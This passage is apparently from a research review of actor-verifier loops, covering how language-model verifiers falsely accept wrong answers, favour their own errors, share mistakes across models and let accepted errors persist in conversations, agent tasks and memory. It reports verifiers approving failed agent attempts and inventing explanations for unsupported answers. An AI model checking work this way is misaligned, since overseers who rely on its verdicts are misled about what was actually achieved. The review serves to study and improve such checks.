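If the verifier's error rates are fixed, any change in the expected acceptance rate *A* is *J* times the change in correctness *Q*, so when *J* is above zero, expected acceptance can't rise while correctness falls. In the worked example, where *J* is 0.5, revising every answer would raise correctness from 50% to 60% and acceptance from 65% to 70%.

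A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that more answers are correct if the verifier's error rates change. For example, if correctness falls from 60% to 50% while the share of wrong answers accepted (ρ₀) rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the share of correct answers rejected (ρ₁) stays at 0.1, acceptance rises from 70% to 80%.

Revision can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted even if the verifier doesn't change. Repairs may remove the errors that are easy to spot, so the verifier misses a larger share of those that remain. Revisions can also introduce new errors that look more plausible than the old ones. In one GSM8K problem from the stress tests of Wu and colleagues, the verifier accepted the correct answer, $75, in four of eight checks. The actor, working from an altered question, then changed the answer to $40, which the verifier accepted in six of eight checks.

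Wu and colleagues add that acceptance can rise while correctness falls when *J* is merely low. With fixed error rates, only sampling noise can cause this, but the noise can easily be larger than the expected change in acceptance. If *J* is 0.05, a ten-point fall in correctness lowers the expected acceptance rate by half a point. The acceptance rate measured on 500 answers with one check each has a standard error of about two points.

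The share of tasks accepted so far is even less informative for a loop that stops at the first acceptance. In the worked example, this share reaches 100% without a round limit, even though 35.5% of the answers are wrong.

### Where the assumptions mislead

The lock-in formula assumes that every check is independent, that the rates stay constant from round to round, and that all wrong answers are equally hard to catch and repair.

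A verifier that missed an error once is likely to miss it again, often because it makes the same mistake as the actor. In Jin and colleagues' five-turn loop, 87.67% of wrong answers that stayed wrong were accepted at least once in five checks. If the checks had been independent, with the models' single-check false acceptance rates, the figure would have been about 99%. Cumulative false acceptance rose by only 9.1 to 15.2 percentage points after the first check, depending on the dataset, whereas one extra independent check with a 71% false acceptance rate would have added about 21 points.

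Assuming independence therefore overstates lock-in for a loop that stops at the first acceptance. In the extreme case, the verifier always accepts the same 40% of errors and rejects the rest however often the actor resubmits them. Lock-in would then be 40%, rather than the 69% calculated by assuming independence.

For a loop that requires several acceptances, assuming that verdicts are independent is far too optimistic. With ρ₀ at 0.4, the chance of five independent false acceptances in a row is about 1%. Lock-in would then drop to 3%, but it stays at 40% if the verifier repeats its verdicts. Liu and colleagues saw runs on one of the hard AIME problems end in false acceptance even though their rule required five passes in a row.

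Yang and colleagues found that both of their measures stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. But Wu and colleagues found that the repair rate for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the one setting where repeated revision helped, fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the actor fixed the easy errors first. If the first-round rates had held, accuracy would have been about 94% after five revisions, but the loop reached 87.5%.

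Lock-in is also more likely than the formula indicates if the repair rate α falls after the first revision. With ρ₀ at 0.4, the probability of lock-in is 69% if α stays at 0.3, but 80% if α drops to 0.03 after the first revision.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally hard to repair and equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that the actor repairs half of its errors 60% of the time and the other half never. The average α is still 0.3, but lock-in rises to 76%, because the errors it can't repair will all be accepted eventually. Variation in how easy errors are to catch lowers lock-in. If the verifier accepts half of the errors 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, the average ρ₀ is still 0.4, but lock-in falls to 58%. We can't tell whether the formula's estimate is too high or too low without knowing which kind of variation is larger.

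The calculated lock-in for the measured settings may also be too high because of a selection effect. Wu and colleagues estimated α from a loop that revised every answer, but a loop that stops at acceptance revises only the errors its verifier caught, which may be easier to fix than the ones it missed.

Reitich tested how well repair and damage rates predict accuracy on new problems, using arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting. Mistral was given a worked solution by Llama 3.2 before it answered. When the new problems had the same mix of levels as those used to measure the rates, the average repair and damage rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When the new problems all came from a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

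The rates also depend on which model supplies the solutions and which revises its answers. Llama's solutions helped Mistral correct 263 of its 327 wrong answers. Mistral's solutions helped Llama correct only 32 of its 81 wrong answers and led it to change 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. An α or β measured for one pairing therefore can't simply be used in the formula for another, even on the same problems.

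## Why verifiers accept wrong answers

Verifiers accept wrong answers for two main reasons. One is shared error, where the actor and verifier make the same mistake on a question. The other is the influence of the answer itself, which leads the verifier to accept an answer it would not have given on its own.

In the earlier collapsed lung example, a model that mixes up left and right both when answering and when checking makes a shared error. Another model might name the correct side when asked directly but accept the wrong side when the prompt proposes it. Hiding the candidate answer from the verifier could prevent this second mistake, but not the shared error.

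### Own errors and other models' errors

Jin and colleagues tested whether the six models in their medical study accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. They collected 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions and had all six models judge each one, for a total of 122,364 judgements. Each judgement used the same prompt in a fresh context, and the prompt did not reveal which model had written the answer.

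A verifier may have a high raw acceptance rate for its own errors because it is lenient towards all errors, or because its errors are more plausible than other models' errors. The researchers therefore fitted a regression with separate terms for each verifier's leniency, the plausibility of each actor's errors, the dataset and the individual question. The regression gives an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a verifier accepts its own error divided by the odds that it accepts a comparable error from another model. The odds of acceptance are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting. If a verifier accepts half of other models' errors, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 3 means that it accepts 75% of comparable errors of its own.

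All six odds ratios were well above 1, with *p* below 0.001 for each. But the models might favour their own outputs whether right or wrong, which researchers call *self-preference*. To check this, Jin and colleagues drew a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, half of them right, and had all six models judge them. The table's last two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers in this sample.

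| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The odds ratios show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. MedGemma's ratio of 8.53 would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to 90%, but in the smaller sample the gap was only 13 percentage points. Ratios from this kind of regression compare judgements of equally difficult items, and they usually suggest a larger effect than the change in the overall rate does.

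On average, the models gave their own wrong answers an advantage of 17.6 points and their own right answers an advantage of 10.5. The difference is 7.09 points (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97), so a uniform self-preference can't explain the whole effect. The evidence from individual models is much weaker. Gemma-4 has a difference of 26 points, while the other five average 3.3. Phi-4 and MedGemma gave the larger advantage to their own right answers. When the researchers expressed the differences as odds ratios and corrected for making six comparisons, none was statistically significant.

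This control may also subtract too much. A verifier that worked out its own answer and accepted whatever matched it would also favour its own right answers, because other models' right answers include some to questions it gets wrong. The 10.5-point advantage for right answers could therefore come partly from the same process that makes a model accept its own errors, rather than entirely from a preference for its own style.

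Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in larger, text-only models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, they tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. Among the 21 models with instruction or reasoning training, those that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

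Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's usefulness by its *gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the actor's initial accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did.

Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models have already checked their work while solving the problem, which may explain why a better solver can be worse at catching its own errors. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the mistakes it can detect, those left in its final answer are mostly ones it can't detect,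 so a second check will accept a larger share of them. This remains a hypothesis, because counting phrases is a crude way to measure checking and the evidence covers only four model families. Still, a rising false acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse at checking.

### The same mistake on a second attempt

A more direct test for shared error is to hide the candidate answer and ask the question again. If the model repeats the mistake, the candidate can't have influenced it. Jin and colleagues did this with 1,503 wrong answers. The models corrected the 8.3% already mentioned. In 75.7% of cases, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it, so some of these are not exact repeats. In the remaining 16.0%, they made a different error or gave no clear answer. The paper's main text reports a repeat rate of 79.0%, using a looser measure.

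On questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, a model that guessed at random would correct half of its errors. These models corrected 13.9%, so most of their errors were stable misjudgments about the image or the question rather than slips that a second look would fix. On open questions, they corrected 7.3%.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines the same kind of stability in text-only models. It calls an error self-consistent if the model gives an equivalent wrong answer in all of 15 further samples, drawn with some randomness. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama from 1 to 70 billion, while all other errors became much rarer. The larger models therefore made fewer errors in total, but a larger share of those errors were self-consistent.

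Self-consistent errors are also harder to catch than errors that vary from sample to sample. One detector in the study, a simple form of same-model verification, asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as its confidence in the answer. Tan and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two datasets, the self-check scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on varying errors, but only between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A detector that measures how much repeated answers disagree scored at least 0.82 on varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, because those answers don't disagree.

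### Errors shared by different models

A second model helps only where it doesn't make the same mistake as the actor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

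Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Even allowing for those factors, more accurate models agreed more on their errors, including models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

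The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model will pass the actor's mistake. Suppose that in 100 questions, the actor gets 30 wrong and the verifier gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on 9. A measure like that of Kim and colleagues gives 9 out of 15, or 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides instead by the number of questions on which at least one model is wrong, which would give 9 out of 35, or 26%. For a loop, the relevant share is 9 of the actor's 30 errors, or 30%.

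The choice of denominator also explains how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, while Lu and colleagues found that better solvers make slightly better verifiers for models from other families. Suppose that a stronger verifier gets only 8 of the actor's 30 wrongly answered questions wrong, and gives the same answer as the actor on 6 of them. When both are wrong, they now agree 75% of the time, up from 60%, but the verifier repeats only 20% of the actor's errors, down from 30%.

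Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They used open questions, which can be answered wrongly in many ways, and counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive wrong option. A verifier from another model family may therefore make nearly independent errors in one subject but catch very few of the actor's errors in another.

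There is less evidence for leading commercial models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions from GPQA. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both assigned it high confidence. The comparison with the fewest shared errors had only 12, and the overlap there was not statistically significant. The results show that models from different companies can be wrong when they confidently agree, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

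### Why more votes may not help

Asking the same verifier several times helps only if its verdicts on the same answer vary. Let *p* be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. If a loop runs *m* checks and all of them must accept the answer, it passes with probability *p*ᵐ. The false acceptance rate is the average of *p*ᵐ over all wrong answers. This average can't fall below the share of wrong answers that the verifier always accepts, however many checks the loop adds.

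The table compares two hypothetical verifiers that both have a 71% false acceptance rate on a single check, the average for the medical models. The first accepts each wrong answer 71% of the time. The second accepts the same 60% of wrong answers on every check and accepts each of the others 27.5% of the time.

| Verifier | One check | Five out of five must accept | At least three out of five must accept |
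|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every wrong answer | 71% | 18.0% | 85.0% |
| 60% always accepted, the rest 27.5% of the time | 71% | 60.1% | 65.3% |

Requiring five unanimous votes from the second verifier removes only about 40% of errors, compared with 29% for a single check, though someone who knew only the 71% might expect it to remove most of them. A majority vote makes matters worse for the first verifier because it amplifies the more common verdict, which is wrong. Requiring unanimity also rejects more right answers. The medical models accepted about 81% of right answers on one check, and if those votes were independent, only 35% would pass five in a row.

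Jin and colleagues took a majority vote over nine checks on two of their datasets. Among the 1,103 answers that received a verdict from every method they compared, the vote passed 76% of the wrong ones. This is a weak test of voting because they set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely output every time, so the nine verdicts should have been almost identical. They also had the models solve each question nine times and accepted a candidate answer if enough of the new answers agreed with it. That rule passed 99.6% of the wrong answers.

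Votes by different models have more potential, but a simple majority can still do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that accepted only unanimous answers could have accepted a wrong one on at most 1.6% of them. That rule would also have rejected the right answer whenever even one model got the question wrong, so it would suit only a system that can leave many questions unanswered.

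### The influence of the answer shown

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *agreement bias* for multimodal models' tendency to approve the behaviour they are judging. The researchers collected about 1,300 attempts by AI agents at tasks on websites and desktop computers. Each verifier received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. The benchmarks' own scripts, some of which the researchers corrected, determined whether the agent had really succeeded.

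Like the medical verifiers, these models were all better at recognising successes than failures. The best, GPT-5, accepted 86% of successful attempts and 22% of failed ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 90% and 36%, and the most lenient, a small Gemini 2.5 model, accepted 96% and 66%. Their verdicts were still far more informative than those of the medical verifiers, with a *J* of 0.64 for GPT-5 against an average of about 0.10.

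In one example, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product and added the first result to the basket without sorting or comparing prices, and the verifier approved. In another, the agent gave an answer that nothing on its screens supported, and the verifier produced an explanation of why the answer was right.

Majority voting made little difference. It raised the share of failures that the verifier caught from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and lowered it from 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks. Andrade and colleagues drew thousands of verdicts to find out why. On failed web attempts, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, so the most common verdict was wrong for many of those attempts. Removing the middle label had a larger effect. With only "success" and "failure" available, the verifier caught 36% of failed web attempts instead of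 47%, perhaps because the middle label gives an uncertain verifier an alternative to full approval.

Self-preference is an unlikely explanation, because the verifiers never saw text the agent had written and most came from different model families than the agents. Shared error is harder to rule out. For example, verifier and agent might both wrongly treat the first search result as the cheapest product. Andrade and colleagues argue that the verifiers often had the knowledge they needed. The models could describe what a good attempt would involve before seeing any attempt, and having them do so raised the share of failures they caught by up to 25 percentage points. So at least some false acceptances must have happened because the model did not apply a standard it could state.

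The clearest evidence that the shown answer influences the verifier comes from a small experiment by Jin and colleagues with Phi-4-Multimodal. They took 255 cases in which the model had accepted a proposed answer but gave a different one when it answered from scratch. They then replaced the first answer with the second and changed nothing else. The model accepted both answers in 187 cases, or 73.3%. In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and the model accepted both in 63 of them.

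Shared error alone can't produce this result. A verifier whose own answer is "yes" should accept "yes" and reject "no". In those 63 cases, the answer the verifier accepted must have depended largely on which one the prompt proposed. Phi-4 was also the strictest of the six verifiers, so it wasn't just approving nearly everything.

The 73.3% rate applies only to questions on which the model had already contradicted itself, which are probably the ones where it was least certain. The experiment also covers only one model.

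In another test, the researchers replaced each medical image with the most similar other image they could find, usually from the same dataset and for the same type of question. The verifiers still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 79.6% of the correct ones. A verifier that accepts an answer for two different images may be judging whether the answer sounds plausible for the question. But the replacement image may well show the same condition, in which case the verifier had no reason to change its verdict.

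### The same error in the model's mouth and the user's

If a model treats its own words differently from other people's, its verdict on an answer could depend on who wrote it, even when the content is identical. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by placing the same mistake in two positions. In the internal condition, the model's own reply began with the mistake, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In the external condition, the user's message contained the mistake, and the model replied to it. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right answer in each condition.

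The mistakes came in three sets. The first contains trivial mistakes, such as answering 3 when asked what 1 + 1 is. The second contains solutions to school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted an error, and the third contains solutions to harder maths problems with errors that language models made themselves. The table gives the average share of mistakes that 14 open models without reasoning training corrected.

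| Set of mistakes | In the user's message | In the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| School maths (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder maths (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Tsui defines the *blind spot* as one minus the internal rate divided by the external rate. If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial mistakes in the user's message but only 42.7% of them in its own reply, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

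Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they corrected more errors in their own replies than in other text. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake, while data from reasoning models contains many. Two interventions support this. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, cut its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%.

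Besides authorship, the two conditions differ in whether the model is in the middle of a reply (internal) or starting a new one (external). Tsui notes that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences, and limits the claim to the role that the text has in the conversation. A model in mid-reply may carry on simply because replies in its training data usually do.

Most actor-verifier loops already use the external condition, because a verifier in a fresh context receives the candidate answer in its prompt as something to check. The blind spot could help explain why an actor doesn't notice an error while writing, but not why the medical verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers, since their prompts presented each one as a "proposed answer".

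The result for models' own natural errors is closer to what happens in a loop. Tsui gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own earlier mistakes in maths and factual questions, presented as part of the user's message. They corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%, close to the 8.3% that the medical models corrected when they answered afresh. The three models may have had the knowledge to catch more, because the test counts only correct final answers and a model might recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to fix it. Two of the same models corrected between 65% and 90% of the planted mistakes in trivial questions and school maths when those mistakes were in the user's message. So when an error is moved out of their own reply, small models correct most of the easy planted mistakes but few of the mistakes they make themselves.

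### How the two causes combine

Jin and colleagues tested verification on PMC-VQA, a set of questions about figures from biomedical papers. The ordinary check accepted 72.5% of wrong answers. When the researchers cancelled each acceptance where the model's fresh answer disagreed with the candidate, 64.9% of wrong answers still passed. By a rough estimate, the model's own answer was the same as the wrong candidate or consistent with it in nine out of ten false acceptances, and in the rest the model accepted an answer that conflicted with its own.

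Shared error explains less than that suggests, because fresh answers matched most wrong candidates (85.6% on this dataset), including many that the verifier rejected. Combining the figures gives an acceptance rate of about 76% for wrong answers that matched the model's own and about 53% for those that didn't. If the match rate was 75.7%, as in the smaller test across all five datasets, the acceptance rates would be 86% and 31%. Both pairs of estimates mix results from separate analyses, so neither is precise. In both, a shared mistake makes acceptance more likely, but the verifiers also accepted many of the wrong answers that they would not have given themselves.

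When a model accepts a wrong answer that matches its own, the cause is still unclear. The model may lack the knowledge to answer the question, or it may be more easily convinced by wording that resembles its own. Jin and colleagues name both shared blind spots and answer style as possible reasons for the own-error effect, but their experiment doesn't separate them. Having another model rewrite each wrong answer before the check would help separate the two. Style would be the likely cause if the own-error effect then disappeared, and the error itself would be more likely if the effect remained.

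When the verifier reads the actor's full solution, persuasive reasoning may also contribute, since a well-argued mistake may be harder to reject than one given without an argument. But verifiers also accepted wrong answers without seeing the actor's reasoning. The medical verifiers saw only short answers, and those of Andrade and colleagues saw only screenshots and actions. A verifier's own explanation could also persuade it to approve a wrong answer, but in the tests by Andrade and colleagues, the explanations seem to have justified most of the wrong verdicts without causing them. When the verifier gave its verdict without reasoning step by step first, it caught slightly fewer failures, 44% instead of 47% on the web tasks and 60% instead of 63% on the desktop tasks.

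## How an accepted error persists in later turns, tasks and training

A wrong answer that has passed a check can persist in the same conversation, in later steps of the task, in an agent's memory, and in a model trained on it. In most experiments on this persistence, researchers either plant the error themselves or start from a model's own mistake and give accurate feedback on it. These experiments show how hard an error is to remove, but because they involve no false verdict, they don't show how much a false acceptance adds to that difficulty.

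### In the conversation

In most loops, when a model revises an answer, its prompt includes its earlier answers and the feedback on them. A wrong answer can influence the revision even without a verdict, because the model can reuse the answer's method, intermediate results and conclusion. A favourable verdict gives the model a reason to keep all of these. In the five-turn medical loop, the old answer and the verdict always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated.

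The influence of the old answer is easier to see when the feedback is accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions from nine tasks. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the solution. This feedback model had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. Models did not retry questions they had answered correctly, so accuracy could not fall.

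Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The solvers included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, a leading model in early 2025. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

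Poor feedback explains only a minority of these failures. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that the two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and version, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Jiang and colleagues found no link between the failures and the model's confidence in its first answer, its likely familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. They also tried sampling 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already given. This raised accuracy, but not to the target, so repeated answers were only part of the problem.

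Every verdict in that experiment was a true rejection. The errors that survived ten of them needed no false acceptance to persist.

In newer results, models use feedback better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a large and a small model could improve flawed responses with and without feedback. Some responses had planted faults, and others came from naturalistic data. The table shows how often the new response fixed the problem.

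| Model and type of fault | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, naturalistic | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, naturalistic | 26% | 53% |

The large model resolved most faults without feedback, while the small one failed on almost half of the naturalistic cases even with feedback. This comparison measures how much accurate feedback helps, but it doesn't measure the harm a false approval would cause.

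Experiments on consistency over turns usually test whether a model keeps a right answer under pressure. Lock-in is the opposite problem, in which approval preserves a wrong answer. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) challenged six models with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed, using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Their consistency score gives a right answer in round *i* a weight of γⁱ, with γ below ½, so one early lapse lowers the score more than lapses in all later rounds combined. One follow-up is worded as agreement with the model but names a wrong option. This comes close to a false verdict, but it tests whether a false statement displaces a right answer.

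Editing the error out of the conversation can work better than commenting on it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *In-Place Feedback*, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini, with access to the true solution, found the first serious error and wrote a correction. In one condition, the open model received the correction as a new message and rewrote its whole answer. In the other, GPT-5-mini replaced the faulty sentence in the open model's response and the system deleted everything after it, so the open model continued from the corrected text.

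Editing in place gave every model higher accuracy than appending messages on all three question sets. On GPQA, it almost doubled Gemma-3-4B's accuracy, to 53%.

Choi and colleagues then used logic puzzles to test what changed between turns. The feedback listed up to two or four wrong entries in the model's solution, with their correct values. With appended messages, the models corrected a steadily smaller share of these entries between the fifth and ninth turns, while they kept a growing share of the right entries over successive turns. They had become less likely to change any entry, right or wrong.

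With editing, the models continued to adopt corrections in later turns. Some of that advantage comes from the method itself, since the editor had already written the correct value into the response and the model only had to keep it. But the models also corrected more of the errors that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

This experiment also involved no false verdict, but it suggests a risk for loops that edit answers automatically, because a model that readily builds on a correct edit would probably build on a wrong one too. Tsui's finding that models seldom correct mistakes in their own replies supports this inference.

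### In later steps of the task

Many agents have to choose a customer, document or meeting and then act on it over several steps. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies what happens to that choice over time. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to find the Northwind Global account, add a note to it, update its renewal date and email its owner, Dana. The records also contain Northwind Labs, whose owner is Sam.

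Suresh Babu and Indukuri call it *binding drift* when an agent finds the right account and later switches to the wrong one, and *error propagation* when it starts with the wrong account and keeps using it. A common remedy for drift, the *entity lock*, stores the first account the agent chooses and makes every later step use it.

One study tested eight models, from the small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 synthetic workflows. When the agents chose the entity themselves and had no lock, 18% of the workflows that began correctly later drifted. In workflows with at least three scored actions, the share of wrong entities rose from 3% in the first two actions to 28% in the third. The lock eliminated drift and kept the error rate below 9%.

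The researchers then planted a wrong choice in the agent's history before the first step. The entry recorded that the agent had already identified the entity, but gave the wrong one. If the agent had a lock, they set it to the same wrong entity. Each row of the table covers 1,280 runs, with 160 workflows for each of the eight models.

| Treatment | Wrong actions | Unnecessary requests for clarification | Workflows completed correctly |
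|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Second check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Second check by Nova Micro | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Check against the true entity | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock helped in the first experiment and did harm in the second because it stops the agent from changing its choice of what "it" or "that account" refers to. Without the lock, the agent works this out again at each step, and can replace a right choice with a wrong one or a wrong choice with a right one.

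A simple calculation shows when a lock is worth having. Let *p* be the chance that the first choice is right, *d* the chance that a later step drifts from a right choice, and *r* the chance that a later step avoids the wrong entity after a bad start. At each later step, the lock prevents *pd* wrong actions on average and causes (1 − *p*)*r*. It therefore helps only if

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*r*

Without the lock, the planted error led to about two thirds fewer wrong actions, so *r* was roughly two thirds. If 10% of later steps drift, the first choice has to be right more than 87% of the time for the lock to reduce errors.

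The lock did the most damage in tasks where one error led to another, like the Northwind example. It raised wrong actions in these tasks from 61 to 1,011, because the wrong account also led to the wrong email recipient. Using a more capable model did not prevent the damage. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong actions rose from 52 to 442, the largest relative increase among the eight models, perhaps because it treated the locked value as authoritative.

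The second check used only the original request and the list of possible entities, not the agent's current choice. If its answer differed from that choice, the answer replaced it. A verifier that checked only whether the agent had added the note to the chosen account would have passed the planted error at every step. Since the agent's own model did nearly as well as Nova Micro at this check, returning to the original request seems to have mattered more than using a different model.

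Neither check increased the share of workflows completed correctly. Questions replaced many of the wrong actions, possibly because the history now contained two different entities. When an action can't be undone, such as emailing a customer, asking an extra question usually does less harm than taking the wrong action.

Like a false acceptance, the planted entry presents a wrong result as settled, but no verifier had judged it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that a lock set to the wrong value is bound to spread that value to some extent, and that their instruction not to switch entities silently may have increased the effect. The experiment measures the harm from treating an error as settled. How often that harm occurs in practice also depends on how often the original check passes such errors.

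### In an agent's memory

Agents that store their past work can also carry an error from one task to the next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this using real verdicts to decide what to store. The three agents wrote code to query medical records (EHRAgent), planned short driving trajectories (AgentDriver) and classified network attacks (CIC-IoT Agent). For each new task, the agent retrieved the most similar past cases and used them as examples. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments.

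The researchers compared four rules for adding completed tasks to memory. The table shows each agent's success rate over the whole run.

| What the agent adds to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that the ground truth confirms | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

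Unlike the medical loop, this design includes comparisons with no check and with a nearly perfect check. Replacing the model's verdict with the ground truth raised success by 2.7 to 13.9 points. False rejections may explain some of that gap, since they keep good examples out. But AgentDriver ended with almost the same number of records under both rules (1,161 and 1,178), so record quality must explain most of that agent's gain.

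Many of the answers accepted into memory must have been wrong. EHRAgent added 1,781 records under the model's verdict, which was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. It answered at most about 750 tasks correctly, so at least 58% of the new records were wrong, even if every right answer was accepted. By the same calculation, at least about a quarter of the new records were wrong for the other two agents.

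Faulty records do harm because agents imitate what they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. To measure the effect of errors, they reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored trajectories with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the gap between the original and corrected runs grew over time, both when the agent stored every trajectory and when a model judged which ones to store. A wrong trajectory can lead to another, which can then be stored in memory too.

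Using the same judge to clean up the memory didn't reliably help. The researchers had the agents delete records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they used ground truth to identify poor results, success rose for all three agents, by up to 4.3 points. When the model judged the results instead, success rose by 0.7 points for EHRAgent but fell by 3.0 for AgentDriver and 7.6 for CIC-IoT Agent.

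Many agents store lessons from past attempts, and these can be wrong even when the verdict was correct, because knowing that an attempt succeeded doesn't reveal which of its actions mattered. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three trials without memory. A language model judged that 52% of the failures came from following a stored item, and that in 20% the item itself was wrong. In one case, the stored rule was that a household task ended once an object was beside a lit lamp, although the attempt behind the rule contradicted it.

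Lee and colleagues then linked each lesson to the original attempt so that the agent could check the lesson. Failures on tasks the agent usually solved without memory fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a failure rate of 9.7%, so ordinary variation between runs, rather than memory, explains many of these failures.

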